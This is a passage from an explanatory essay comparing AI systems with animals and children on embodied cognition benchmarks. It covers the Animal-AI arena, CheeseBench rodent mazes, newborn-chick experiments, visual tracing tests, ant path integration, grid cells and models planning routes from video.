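With only three mice, the rank-sum test, one of the methods that Feather and colleagues suggest, cannot reject any model at the usual 5 percent level. Suppose the mice are at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another. A model at distances of 4, 4 and 5 from them fits in well and one at 20, 21 and 22 does not, but the test cannot reject either. Six numbers split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and in two of those the groups don't overlap, so complete separation would happen by chance one time in ten. A laboratory could therefore make the test easier to pass by studying fewer mice. The separate check on the size of the distances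 would reject the second model, but a less obvious failure could pass both tests.

Feather and colleagues accept that scarce or noisy data can make the test too lenient, and recommend checking how the similarity between animals changes as researchers add recordings. They also note that a model trained on many individuals may come to represent an average. Such a model could be closer to each mouse than the mice are to one another, yet not behave like any real mouse. For models meant to explain individual differences, they suggest a stricter standard, in which several copies of the model should differ from one another as much as real animals do.

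### Why some researchers also compare brain activity

Feather and colleagues' "NeuroAI Turing test" requires a model to match an animal's brain activity as well as its behaviour, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, one pupil may remember that seven eights are 56 while another adds up eights, and both would write the same answer. Under the same statistical rule, the model's internal activity may differ from an animal's by no more than one animal's differs from another's.

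Models already come close to passing for some parts of the brain. In the area that macaque monkeys use to recognise objects, the best models are about 90 percent as similar to a monkey as monkeys are to each other, and the figure for the mouse's visual cortex is nearly as high. Models score far lower for part of the monkey's frontal cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that no existing model of a whole brain would pass.

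Requiring a machine to work internally like an animal makes sense for neuroscientists who want to explain how a brain works. It is much less useful for judging general intelligence, because a machine might solve a mouse's problems well by a method that no mouse uses. Looking inside a robot mouse could help to show that it is a bundle of separate programs, but brains have specialised parts too. Giving the robot a problem that none of those programs was written for would be more informative.

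### The Animal-AI arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a virtual laboratory that tests whether a machine can solve the kinds of problems that animals solve, without requiring it to imitate any species.

The laboratory is a simulated square arena, 40 units on each side, with gravity, friction and collisions. The agent is a ball one unit wide that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. It usually sees through a single camera. Touching a green ball earns points and ends the trial, while yellow balls earn points and usually let it continue. Touching a red ball or a red area of floor ends the trial in failure. The agent also loses a little of its score with every step, which pushes it to act quickly, as hunger does a rat, and it loses points faster on orange areas. Experimenters add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to build the tasks they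 need.

The designers wrote 300 tasks in three versions each, 900 in all. The tasks fall into ten levels, from fetching food in an empty arena to using objects as tools.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a task from the eighth level in which the agent sees a green ball in the middle of a red area. The agent's view then goes black while the ball rolls behind a wall on the left. An agent that only follows the colour green now has nothing to follow. One that goes to where it last saw the ball will enter the red area and fail. The agent has to work out that the ball still exists, that it has moved, and that the wall could be hiding it.

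Even if the agent succeeded, that would not prove it had worked this out, because it might have learned in training to look behind every wall. Psychologists face the same problem with animals, so in experiments with newborn chicks they sometimes use two screens, one too small to hide the object. A chick searching at random will then often choose the wrong screen. The 900 tasks serve a similar purpose by testing each ability in many different layouts.

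### The competition and the children

In 2019 some 60 teams spent four months preparing agents for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. They could practise in the arena with all the objects, but they never saw the test tasks. As a baseline, the organisers wrote a simple program that turned towards the side of its view with more food-coloured pixels and away from danger colours. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, reported the percentage of tests passed in twelve categories, including these five:

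| Category | Colour-following program | Average of entries that beat it overall | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-shaped mazes with two visible choices | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Mazes with several arms | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Detours around a barrier | 0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Food that goes out of sight | 0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The baseline program, which only compares colours, passed almost three-quarters of the Y-mazes, so a high score on them is weak evidence of any more advanced ability. The detours are more revealing because the agent has to move away from the food to reach it.

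The winning agent, Trrrrr, learned by reinforcement learning. Its developer also gave it a small reward for gaining height, which made it seek out ramps. The developer, not the agent, had correctly guessed that ramps would be useful in the tests.

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) then gave children aged 6 to 10 40 tasks, four from each level. The researchers analysed 52 of the 59 children who finished, excluding those who had failed at least half of the easiest level. Applying the same rule to the AI agents left 30. On average, the children earned 61 percent of the available points and the agents 34 percent. The last column below shows the chance that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, with ties counting as half.

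| Level | What the agent has to do | Chance that the AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2 | Choose the better of several rewards | 43% |
| 3 | Get around walls, ramps and tunnels | 3% |
| 4 | Avoid dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Work out where unseen food must be | 13% |
| 6 | Cope with changed colours and surfaces | 10% |
| 7 | Carry on when the view goes dark | 19% |
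| 8 | Remember food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
| 9 | Compare larger numbers of rewards | 14% |
| 10 | Use objects to reach food | 25% |

The differences on levels 1 and 2 were not statistically significant. The figure for level 10 is comparatively high because the children did badly there too.

The agents' mistakes are better evidence than their total scores. The agent Trrrrr solved one maze with a Y-shaped fence but did very poorly on a version in which it and the food had swapped places. A child who understands that fences block the way would not usually have trouble with this change. The two best agents had almost identical total scores but very different strengths. On level 1, one did better than 97 percent of the children and the other did better than 46 percent.

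Several features of the study make the size of the gap uncertain. The children had twice as long for each task, because they react more slowly and saw the arena on ordinary screens. They also watched a two-minute introduction and could practise first. Age made no clear difference to their scores, but experience with joystick-controlled games did, so the scores partly measured how well they could steer.

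Later results were hardly better. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program that builds a world model, for 25 million steps. Its training included one version of every test task, yet it would have finished only 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition. A set of hand-written rules would have come 27th, though it had the advantage of exact distances to objects.

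*A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks as the children. The language models passed some tasks on the first two levels and few after that. They did worse than the children throughout and never beat the ten best competition agents.

The set-up put the models at a disadvantage. They controlled the ball by writing short commands such as "turn 180 degrees", and received only one picture after each command. A model that turned around could therefore miss food it had passed halfway through the turn. Each model had only 30 commands per task, and often had to use some of them to line the ball up again after rolling slightly past the food. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that these difficulties may have hidden some of what the models understood. The results are also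 a poor guide to current models because they are two years old and scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly since.

The arena also leaves out most of motor control, because the agent is a ball without limbs. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) replaces the ball with a four-legged agent that has eight joints and adds a level with rough ground, but it reports no scores.

### Language models in rodent mazes

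*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested language models on nine standard laboratory experiments for rats and mice. The table gives the full number of trials, the maximum number of steps per trial and the success rate Bugaud estimated for trained rodents.

| Experiment | What the animal has to do | Trials × steps | Rodents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Find a platform hidden under water | 20 × 500 | 85% |
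| Barnes maze | Find the one real escape hole | 16 × 300 | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the right arm by the right route | 40 × 300 | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the correct arm | 40 × 200 | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without going back | 20 × 400 | 70% |
| Delayed non-match | After a pause, pick the option it was not shown | 100 × 50 | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Learn which lever brings food | 50 × 100 | 90% |
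| Shuttle box | Change sides at a signal to avoid a shock | 40 × 50 | 70% |
| Place preference | Prefer the chamber where it got rewards | 12 × 300 | 75% |

The model receives each maze as a grid of text characters. Hash signs are walls, an arrow shows where the model is and which way it faces, and in some mazes a letter G marks the goal. It can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay, and usually chooses up to eight moves at a time. It sees its last five observations and can keep notes of up to 500 characters. The instructions are the same for all nine experiments and do not reveal the goal, so the model has to discover it from the rewards.

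Several leading models appear to have outscored the rats and mice, which averaged 78.9 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.7 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at 82.2 percent. The best of the smaller, freely downloadable models scored 68 percent, and random moves scored 38 percent.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because no rodent did these versions of the tasks. Bugaud took learning curves from published experiments, which measured things like swimming distance or number of errors, and estimated what share of trials would have counted as a success. Bugaud describes these estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points. The 70 percent for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while inactive rats reached about 53 percent.

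The scoring method also favored the models. Each model did every task in three views: from above, from above but cropped around its own position, and in a rough first-person perspective. Bugaud then counted only its best view for each task. The leading models had only ten trials per view, so chance could raise their best score. A model with a true success rate of 70 percent in every view would average about 82 percent under this rule. Bugaud reports that using only the full view from above lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 percent, which could be above or below the rodents' score. Another difference favors the rodents, because their figures come from the end of their training, while the models' scores include their first attempts.

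Results varied widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.7 solved every trial of the radial arm maze, where no downloadable model got beyond 10 percent. On the shuttle box, though, most of the leading models succeeded only 10 to 40 percent of the time, while one downloadable model reached 95 percent. A basic reinforcement-learning program with no language reached 100 percent on the shuttle box but failed every spatial maze.

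Bugaud suggests that the leading models are too cautious about acting when they are unsure what brings rewards. The number of trials may also matter, since these models had ten per view, compared with 40 in the full protocol. A model that needs eight trials to understand the signal will average poorly over ten trials but well over 40. A longer run could show which explanation is right.

### Whether a typed maze is still a maze

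In the real water maze, a mouse swims in a round pool with a hidden platform and has to remember where the platform is relative to landmarks around the room. In the text version, the platform appears on the map as a symbol. Bugaud found that a simple route-finding program could read the symbol and succeed every time. A model can likewise solve the task by reading the map, so a high score is not good evidence of spatial memory.

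The view from above creates a similar problem for the other spatial mazes. A rat never sees the plan of a maze, and the experimenter wants to measure how well it can learn the layout from inside. Language models may also have been trained on the thousands of papers that describe these mazes, so a model could recognise a radial arm maze from its shape and recall how rats solve it.

In the experiments on learning from reward, the typed version keeps more of what matters. A signal still comes before something unpleasant, and moving prevents it, so the model has to discover the same connection. But the model gets help that rats don't, because the instructions advise it to repeat what brings reward and change what doesn't.

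When Bugaud gave the downloadable models an image of the maze from above, the best score fell from 68 to 50 percent, which Bugaud attributes to poor image quality. A better image would still only test whether a model can read an overhead plan. A moving first-person view, like the one in Animal-AI, is much closer to the rodent's task.

### Whether imitation is intelligence

A more general objection to the embodied Turing test is that animals do not always behave intelligently. Beavers, for instance, will pile sticks and mud on a loudspeaker that plays the sound of running water. A perfect imitation would have to do the same, and a machine that ignored the loudspeaker and mended the real leak would fail. Feather and colleagues note that superhuman ability would likewise count as a failure in a model of the human brain.

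Supporters of the imitation test can rightly reply that a machine couldn't imitate a beaver convincingly by replaying recordings, because on an unfamiliar stream it has to find suitable branches, fit them together and respond when the water breaks through. But this makes the unfamiliar stream the important part of the test, so the machine wouldn't need to resemble a beaver. Engineers could check whether the dam holds and how much practice the machine needed, and allow it to build better than a beaver.

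Reproducing a mind's mistakes is useful when the aim is to understand that mind. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments from more than 30 laboratories, scores AI models on how closely they reproduce people's answers, whether or not those answers are correct. A model with a high score predicts human judgement well but may not have good judgement itself.

### Failures that come from the set-up

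A machine may have the ability being tested but fail because of how it has to see or act. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have mistaken this kind of failure in animals for a lack of ability. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) give the example of experiments in which someone put a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the treat there. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. But the dogs were following the container, and other methods suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects.

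Language models have had similar trouble with long sums. They read text in chunks that may contain several digits, which makes it hard to line up the columns. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly. In Bugaud's experiments, one model's score ranged from 20 to 57 percent depending on settings such as how many past moves it could see and how many it had to plan at once. Some of that range is chance, because there were few trials.

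Some researchers respond that testing the model by itself makes no sense. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, argues that researchers should study the agent in its environment. This is clearly right for a household robot, since one that understands cups but can't steer its hand will still break them. But this approach is less helpful for finding out why the robot failed, which requires easy control tasks that involve the same seeing and steering as the main test. An agent that can fetch a visible ball but not a hidden one probably has trouble with hidden objects, while one that can fetch neither may be unable to steer.

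Differences in senses and motives are hard to remove from tests that compare machines with animals. A rat in a maze may follow a scent trail that a camera can't detect, and it searches because it is hungry. A shock makes many rats freeze, which interferes with learning to run to the other side of a shuttle box. A language model receives the shock only as a negative number, so the rat and the model can fail the same test for unrelated reasons. Giving the machine a sense of smell and a simulated fear of shocks would make the comparison fairer to the rat, but it wouldn't make the test a better measure of general intelligence. Researchers can learn more by testing the same ability in several ways and checking whether the results agree.

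### Successes that come from a shortcut

The opposite mistake is to credit a machine with more ability than it has. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. Hans was responding to slight movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability when a simpler one is enough.

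The colour-following program in the Animal-AI competition directly applies this rule. Before crediting an agent with planning, researchers can check whether a program that certainly doesn't plan gets the same score. Comparative psychologists also record an animal's first attempt at a new problem, because later attempts may depend on habit. Beyret and colleagues showed that machines also need testing on new problems. They trained an agent on one kind of small maze until it solved 99 percent of them. It solved 78 percent of slightly larger mazes and 41 percent of circular ones. An agent trained only on scattered walls solved 39 percent of the circular mazes, so training on mazes gave almost no advantage there.

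Unlike horses, language models can mislead people by explaining themselves. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that they can reason aloud, apologise and describe their own limitations, and that their developers' instructions may change how capable they seem. A model's fluent explanation of how it solved a maze therefore can't replace testing it on another one.

The same caution applies to people, whom researchers often assume to be good at anything an animal can do. Children earned 61 percent of the points on the Animal-AI tasks, where Beyret and colleagues had expected human scores close to 100 percent. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues note that children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook, as Betty the crow did, until they are 8 to 10 years old.

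## Perception and navigation

Agents in the Animal-AI arena had to see, remember and steer at the same time, so a low score does not show which of these went wrong. Other experiments test perception and navigation more directly, by measuring only what an animal or machine recognises, or which route it takes.

### Looking in order to act

Animals mostly look because they are about to do something, and they move to get the view they need. A praying mantis sways from side to side before it jumps. If its head moves 1 centimetre, a twig 10 centimetres away shifts by almost 6 degrees across its view, while one a metre away shifts by about half a degree. The mantis uses the size of the shift to judge how far it has to jump.

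People move their eyes for a similar reason. Only a small patch at the centre of the human eye picks up fine detail, so the eyes jump to a new spot about three times a second. The Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus showed people a painting of a family in a room and asked them different questions about it. They looked mostly at faces when asked how old the family members were, and at clothes and furniture when asked how rich the family was.

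*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea in computer vision to work from the 1980s, which showed that some problems, such as working out an object's shape from its shading, have a single answer only if the camera can move. *ActiveWAM* (2026) describes robot controllers that direct their own gaze. On one set of tasks for two humanoid robots, these controllers succeeded up to 17 percentage points more often than the best rival controller. Gaze may not explain the whole gain, because the controllers also used past observations in a new way. Their gaze moved about 0.75 seconds ahead of the action, much as people making tea look at the kettle about half a second before they touch it.

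To act, an animal needs two more perceptual abilities. It has to recognise objects from new angles, because it rarely approaches them from the same side twice. It also has to expect objects to go on existing when hidden, so that a hen, for example, can keep track of chicks that walk behind a bush.

### Raising chicks and machines in the same room

Newborn chicks are good subjects for studying these abilities because they can walk on their first day, and researchers can control everything they see from the moment they hatch. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to the first moving thing they see and try to stay close to it.

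*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared machines with chicks that Justin Wood had raised for an earlier study. The chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone for two weeks in chambers where two of the walls were screens. In the first week, each chick saw only one object, a computer-drawn shape that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds.

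In the second week, one screen often showed the chick's own object while the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The chick presumably stayed near the object it took for its own. The chick's own object now appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, while the unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle at which the chick had seen its own. On most of these trials, the unfamiliar object therefore matched the chick's earlier view more closely, pixel by pixel, than the chick's own object did.

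The researchers built a copy of the chambers in a video-game program for the machines. Each artificial chick had a simple body with a low-resolution camera, and could turn or move forwards and backwards. It learned by reinforcement learning over a million steps. Its only rewards came from a built-in "curiosity" program, for views that were new or hard to predict. The researchers tried three such programs and trained 312 artificial chicks in all.

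| | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time near their own object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised their object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21 percent of the machines consistently preferred the wrong object, the one that matched more closely dot by dot. The machines also varied much more than the chicks did, although they all had the same design.

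The experiment rules out one common explanation for why machines do worse than animals, that the animal had more or better experience to learn from. But it doesn't show that the machines couldn't recognise the object. Chicks seek what is familiar, while these machines learned to seek what was new, so a machine might have recognised its object and had no reason to stay near it. Pak and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks like theirs learned to recognise objects across angles from the same kind of chamber. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood found the same with transformers in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). They trained the networks on pictures recorded in a virtual chamber. A separate program could then tell from the networks' internal activity which object a picture showed, but the networks never had to act on that information.

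Machines also failed in a later experiment that did require action. Manju Garimella and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines*, raised chicks with one object in front of one background. All the chicks recognised the object against new backgrounds, but none of the artificial chicks did.

Chicks also expect hidden objects to persist, apparently without having to learn it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Justin Wood and colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen came out from behind another. Although the chicks saw thousands of these impossible events and no normal ones, they still looked for the object where it had disappeared.

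### Pictures that take more than one look

Language models that accept images have had far more visual training than any chick. Zhang and colleagues used ActiveVision, a benchmark published in July 2026, to test how well these multimodal models look at a picture. It has 85 items, five for each of 17 kinds of task.

One task shows a tangled rope with letters beside it. The viewer has to start at one end, follow the rope through every crossing and list the letters in the order the rope passes them. The answer depends on which way the rope goes at each crossing. A single look is enough to see a tangled rope with, say, eight letters, but that description fits thousands of different tangles. People follow the rope with their eyes, keep their place, and go back when they lose it.

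The other tasks are equally hard to solve from a description. Twenty dots scattered over a picture form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction, which is too much to describe in a sentence or two. A multimodal model converts the picture into a fixed series of numbers once, at the start, but it can still draw on different parts of that series while it reasons. It is therefore unclear from the model's design alone whether it can do the equivalent of looking at the picture again.

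| Kind of task | Items | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | People (average of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting things scattered over a picture | 25 | 3 | 2 | 23.7 |
| Following a path | 25 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Comparing shapes and patterns | 35 | 5 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 85 | 9 | 3 | 81.7 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, at 10.6 percent, while people averaged 96.1 percent and needed about half a minute per item. Without the picture, GPT-5.5 still got two items right by guessing. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest brought only seven more correct answers and made each item cost nearly a hundred times as much.

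A list of letters with one mistake counts as wrong, so a model that followed the rope correctly at four out of five crossings would complete six crossings only 26 percent of the time. But the models did much worse. On three of the path tasks, most attempts went wrong at the first or second step, and no model completed a single path in 18 full runs of the test. On the counting tasks, they missed a larger share of the objects when there were more of them. When comparing two panels, they mostly answered that nothing had changed.

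Only three people took the test. An image generator drew the final pictures and could have introduced errors, though the people's near-perfect scores suggest that it introduced few. A bigger limitation for the testing claim is that no animal took the test. Many monkeys probably follow branches with their eyes, but counting patches of fabric that match a template is a human task, even if it requires an evolutionarily old ability.

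That study tested models from mid-2026, and newer ones still have trouble. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks about scientific images, three times each, with tools for inspecting the images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 64 percent of the tasks right all three times, and GPT-6 Astra was two tasks behind. Using the tools more often did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used them 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same. The tasks also require scientific knowledge, so these scores can't be compared with those for tracing a rope.

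Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives simpler examples. One is a question about whether two more white books would fit on the shelf in a photograph of a law library. They would, because the shelf has gaps. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that there was too little space. Elorian presumably chose striking failures for its announcement, so these examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

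### Where models match people

Models do very well at some other visual tasks, such as judging which of two objects is larger. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025), the leading models of early 2025 got this right 92 to 100 percent of the time, and people 93 percent. When the models had to combine several views to work out where an object was, none got above 70 percent, while people were right more than 90 percent of the time. Some of the older models in the study also tended to judge that blue objects moved faster than green ones, which suggests that they weren't really measuring speed.

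In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on eight sets of questions. One of them, CoreCognition, follows the stages of child development that the psychologist Jean Piaget described, from babies' understanding of objects to teenagers' formal reasoning. GPT-5 scored 84.4 percent overall, close to the human score of 87.0, though the separate scores are more informative.

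| Ability | GPT-5 | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that an amount stays the same when its shape changes | 96.3% | 88.9% | 48.4% |
| Recognising a thing as unchanged when it looks different | 92.7% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| Working out what someone sees from another position | 80.0% | 92.0% | 40.1% |
| Predicting simple physical events | 75.8% | 91.5% | 48.3% |
| Knowing that a hidden object still exists | 70.0% | 88.1% | 40.0% |

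GPT-5 did better than people on most of the formal reasoning that Piaget placed last in child development. It fell furthest behind people on hidden objects, which newborn chicks can handle. Moravec observed a similar pattern in 1988. The exact gap is uncertain because the hidden-object subtest is small and GPT-5 scored 62.5 percent on it when the instructions were worded differently.

A model can also succeed at one of these tasks for a different reason than an animal does. GPT-5 scored 73.7 out of 100 at estimating the sizes of objects in videos of rooms, while people scored 60.4. According to Cai and colleagues, it identifies the object and bases its answer on how big such objects usually are. In one example, it estimated that a garage door was 2 metres high, which is typical, but the true height was 2.7 metres. This method works well for standard furniture but would be of little use to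 a mantis, which needs to know how far away a particular twig is.

### How an ant finds its way home

The simplest form of navigation needs no landmarks. A desert ant searching for food wanders far from its nest over bare ground, then runs home in a nearly straight line. It does this by path integration, keeping a running total of the distance and direction of each stretch it walks.

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. With east and north as the two axes, its position is

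(30, 0) + (0, 40) = (30, 40)

and the way home is the reverse of that, (−30, −40). Its length is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres, in a direction about 37 degrees west of due south. The ant doesn't have to remember the corner, only the running total.

Experiments show that ants do something like this. If someone picks up an ant that is about to return to its nest and puts it down 20 metres further east, it runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from where it was picked up, and arrives 20 metres east of the nest. Ants get their direction from patterns in the light of the sky, and their distance from something like a step count. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues glued stilts to the legs of ants that had walked 10 metres to some food. With their longer strides, the ants overshot the nest by about 5 metres.

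The weakness of path integration is that errors accumulate. An ant that sets off for home 5 degrees off course will be 4.4 metres from its nest after 50 metres. How fast errors build up on the way out depends on how the ant knows which way it is facing. Suppose it makes a random error of about 1 degree at every metre of the 70-metre outward walk:

| Source of the heading | Typical error in position after 70 metres |
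|---|---|
| A compass that the ant reads afresh at every metre | 0.15 metres |
| A running total of the ant's own turns | 5 metres |

With a compass, each error moves the ant's estimate sideways by less than 2 centimetres, and errors to the left and right partly cancel. Without one, an error of 1 degree at the start rotates the rest of the walk and shifts the estimated endpoint by almost 90 centimetres. Each later metre adds another such error, with a smaller effect because less of the walk remains. This is why animals that navigate over any distance use the sky, landmarks or smells to correct their estimate. When an ant doesn't find its nest where it expected, it searches in widening loops.

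### Maps in brains and in trained networks

An ant can get home by following its running total, but it can't use the total alone to get from one feeding place to another. It would need a cognitive map, an internal record of where places lie relative to one another, which an animal can use for routes it has never taken. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats have such maps, partly because they could find detours and shortcuts. Researchers still disagree about whether insects have them.

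The place cells and grid cells that track a rat's location are the best candidates for the rat's map. Grid cells keep firing in a regular pattern for a while in the dark, so they seem to update the animal's position from its own movement, as path integration requires. A single grid cell is ambiguous because it fires at many spots, but groups of cells with different spacings can resolve this. In a corridor, for example, one group's pattern might repeat every 3 metres and another's every 4. The first group would fire the same way at 2 metres and 5 metres, and the second would fire the same way at 1 metre and 5 metres. Together, the two groups would distinguish 5 metres from both other positions, because their combined pattern repeats only every 12 metres.

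If grid-like patterns are a good way to keep track of position, a network that learns the same task might develop them too. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei reported this in 2018, as did Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Both groups trained networks to estimate their position from their movements, and some of the networks' units developed grid-like patterns that nobody had programmed. An agent that Banino's group built on such a network could take shortcuts through simulated mazes.

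In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed the conclusion. They trained thousands of networks with different settings. Nearly all of them learned path integration, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended largely on how the researchers had trained the network to report its position, in particular on whether the artificial place cells it had to imitate had a special response pattern. On this view, the grids came from choices that researchers had made with grids in mind. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their mathematical theory of the effect predicts which settings produce grids, so choosing those settings is not arbitrary.

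Both sides can be right, since the theory may explain when grids form even if path integration alone doesn't produce them. The less famous half of the result matters more for the claim about building AI. Most of the networks learned to track their position without grid cells, so engineers can give a machine this ability without copying the mechanism rats use.

### Planning a route from a video

Rats can explore a building and later choose a route through it. In *Mind over Space*, Zhu, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested whether multimodal models can do the same after watching a video. Each video is a camera tour of a simulated home, and most last more than four minutes. The model then receives a starting point and a destination. It must write a map of the main landmarks with their coordinates, followed by a route from one landmark to the next. A simulator follows the route, which succeeds if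 it is passable and ends within a metre of the destination.

On average, models placed the destination correctly 5.5 percent of the time and produced a working route 3.8 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.8 and 5.8 percent, respectively, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.3 and 3.9 percent. The rectangles the models drew for landmarks on their maps overlapped the true ones by less than 5 percent on average.

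Zhu and colleagues contrast this with people's sense of space, but they report no human scores. Most people who had just toured an unfamiliar flat could walk from the bed to the sofa, but far fewer could write down the coordinates of both to within a metre. The task requires more precision than ordinary navigation, because someone walking to a sofa can see it and correct their course.

Models do much better when they don't have to produce the numbers. In *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about routes through real rooms, such as which object hangs on the wall at the end of a described path. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.4 percent right and GPT-5 got 83.0 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But the format doesn't fully explain these scores, because GPT-5 did much worse on multiple-choice questions about routes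 in videos of rooms in the tests by Cai and colleagues. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, it got 18 in those tests and people got 94. Its 83.0 percent on the questions from Zhang, Yang and colleagues would be 77 on that scale.

The most likely reason for the difference is the form of the answers. When the answer is an object, a model can do well by relying on which things appeared near one another in the video, but to give a series of left and right turns, it has to track which way it would be facing at every point. Path integration depends most on this heading, which is also where models seem weakest. GPT-5 scored 14 on questions about the direction of one object from another, while people scored 94.

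The newest models have improved at making maps. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives an AI agent about 20 photographs of a flat and asks for a floor plan that shows which rooms connect and how large they are. It covers 50 flats, and the agent can keep notes from one to the next. On a scale from 0 for random plans to 1 for perfect ones, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from earlier in the year, ranks far lower. People score low because drawing a floor plan from photographs is hard for them too, so the task is less like everyday navigation than it sounds.

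### Why models can solve small mazes

Models fail at planning a walk to the sofa, even though several of them did well on CheeseBench's text-based mazes. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra has effectively reached human parity on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

But a typed maze already includes much of the information the model has to work out in the video test, such as where the walls are and which way it is facing.

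Feedback makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a model chooses correctly at nine junctions out of ten. If it has to write out a ten-junction route in advance, it will get the whole route right only about 35 percent of the time. If it moves one step at a time and sees the result, it can recover from a wrong turn with a few extra steps and still arrive. Planning from memory without feedback is like an ant walking without a compass, because nothing corrects an early mistake.

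### Poor input or poor reasoning

Some of these failures may come from how models receive images. A model divides a picture into patches and may lose fine detail before it starts to reason. It often receives video as a few dozen still frames, so it can miss a camera turn that a person watching the whole video would notice. If that were the main problem, the low scores would be poor evidence about general intelligence, just as they would be for a person who took the test without the glasses they need.

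In a second round of ActiveVision, agents could write programs to measure the picture and could view enlarged parts of it any number of times. Claude Fable 5 went from 3 to 43 correct answers out of 85, and GPT-5.5 from 9 to 32. This shows that much of the original failure lay in getting information out of the picture. But the agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item and still made mistakes. On a hedge maze, one agent's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path and drew a route straight through it. The agent looked at the drawing and approved it, though a person would have seen the mistake at a glance.

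Choosing where to look is a separate skill from understanding what one sees. *3DHarnessBench* (2026) tested how well models could reproduce a three-dimensional object in computer code. Gemini 3.1 Pro did substantially better with views of the object chosen by Claude Fable 5 than with views it chose itself, so its main weakness was in choosing views. MiniMax M3 had trouble even with good views. The comparison used only ten objects, so it is suggestive at best.

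Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether perception was to blame by giving the models the true map of each home as text. Working routes rose from about 4 percent to about 12 percent, far fewer than expected if perception had been the only problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed the destination correctly 30 percent of the time but found a working route only 13 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is spatial reasoning, not sight. That seems right for these models, although some routes may have failed only because of the strict format required.

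Training reduces this weakness, however. Zhu and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on about 21,000 examples of the same task, after which it produced working routes 38 percent of the time, about ten times the average of the models without this training. Because the model had no body, its improvement counts against the idea that a machine must learn about space by moving through it, at least for planning on paper. The result also shows how a high score can come from practice on one kind of task, which is the problem Chollet raised about skill in games.

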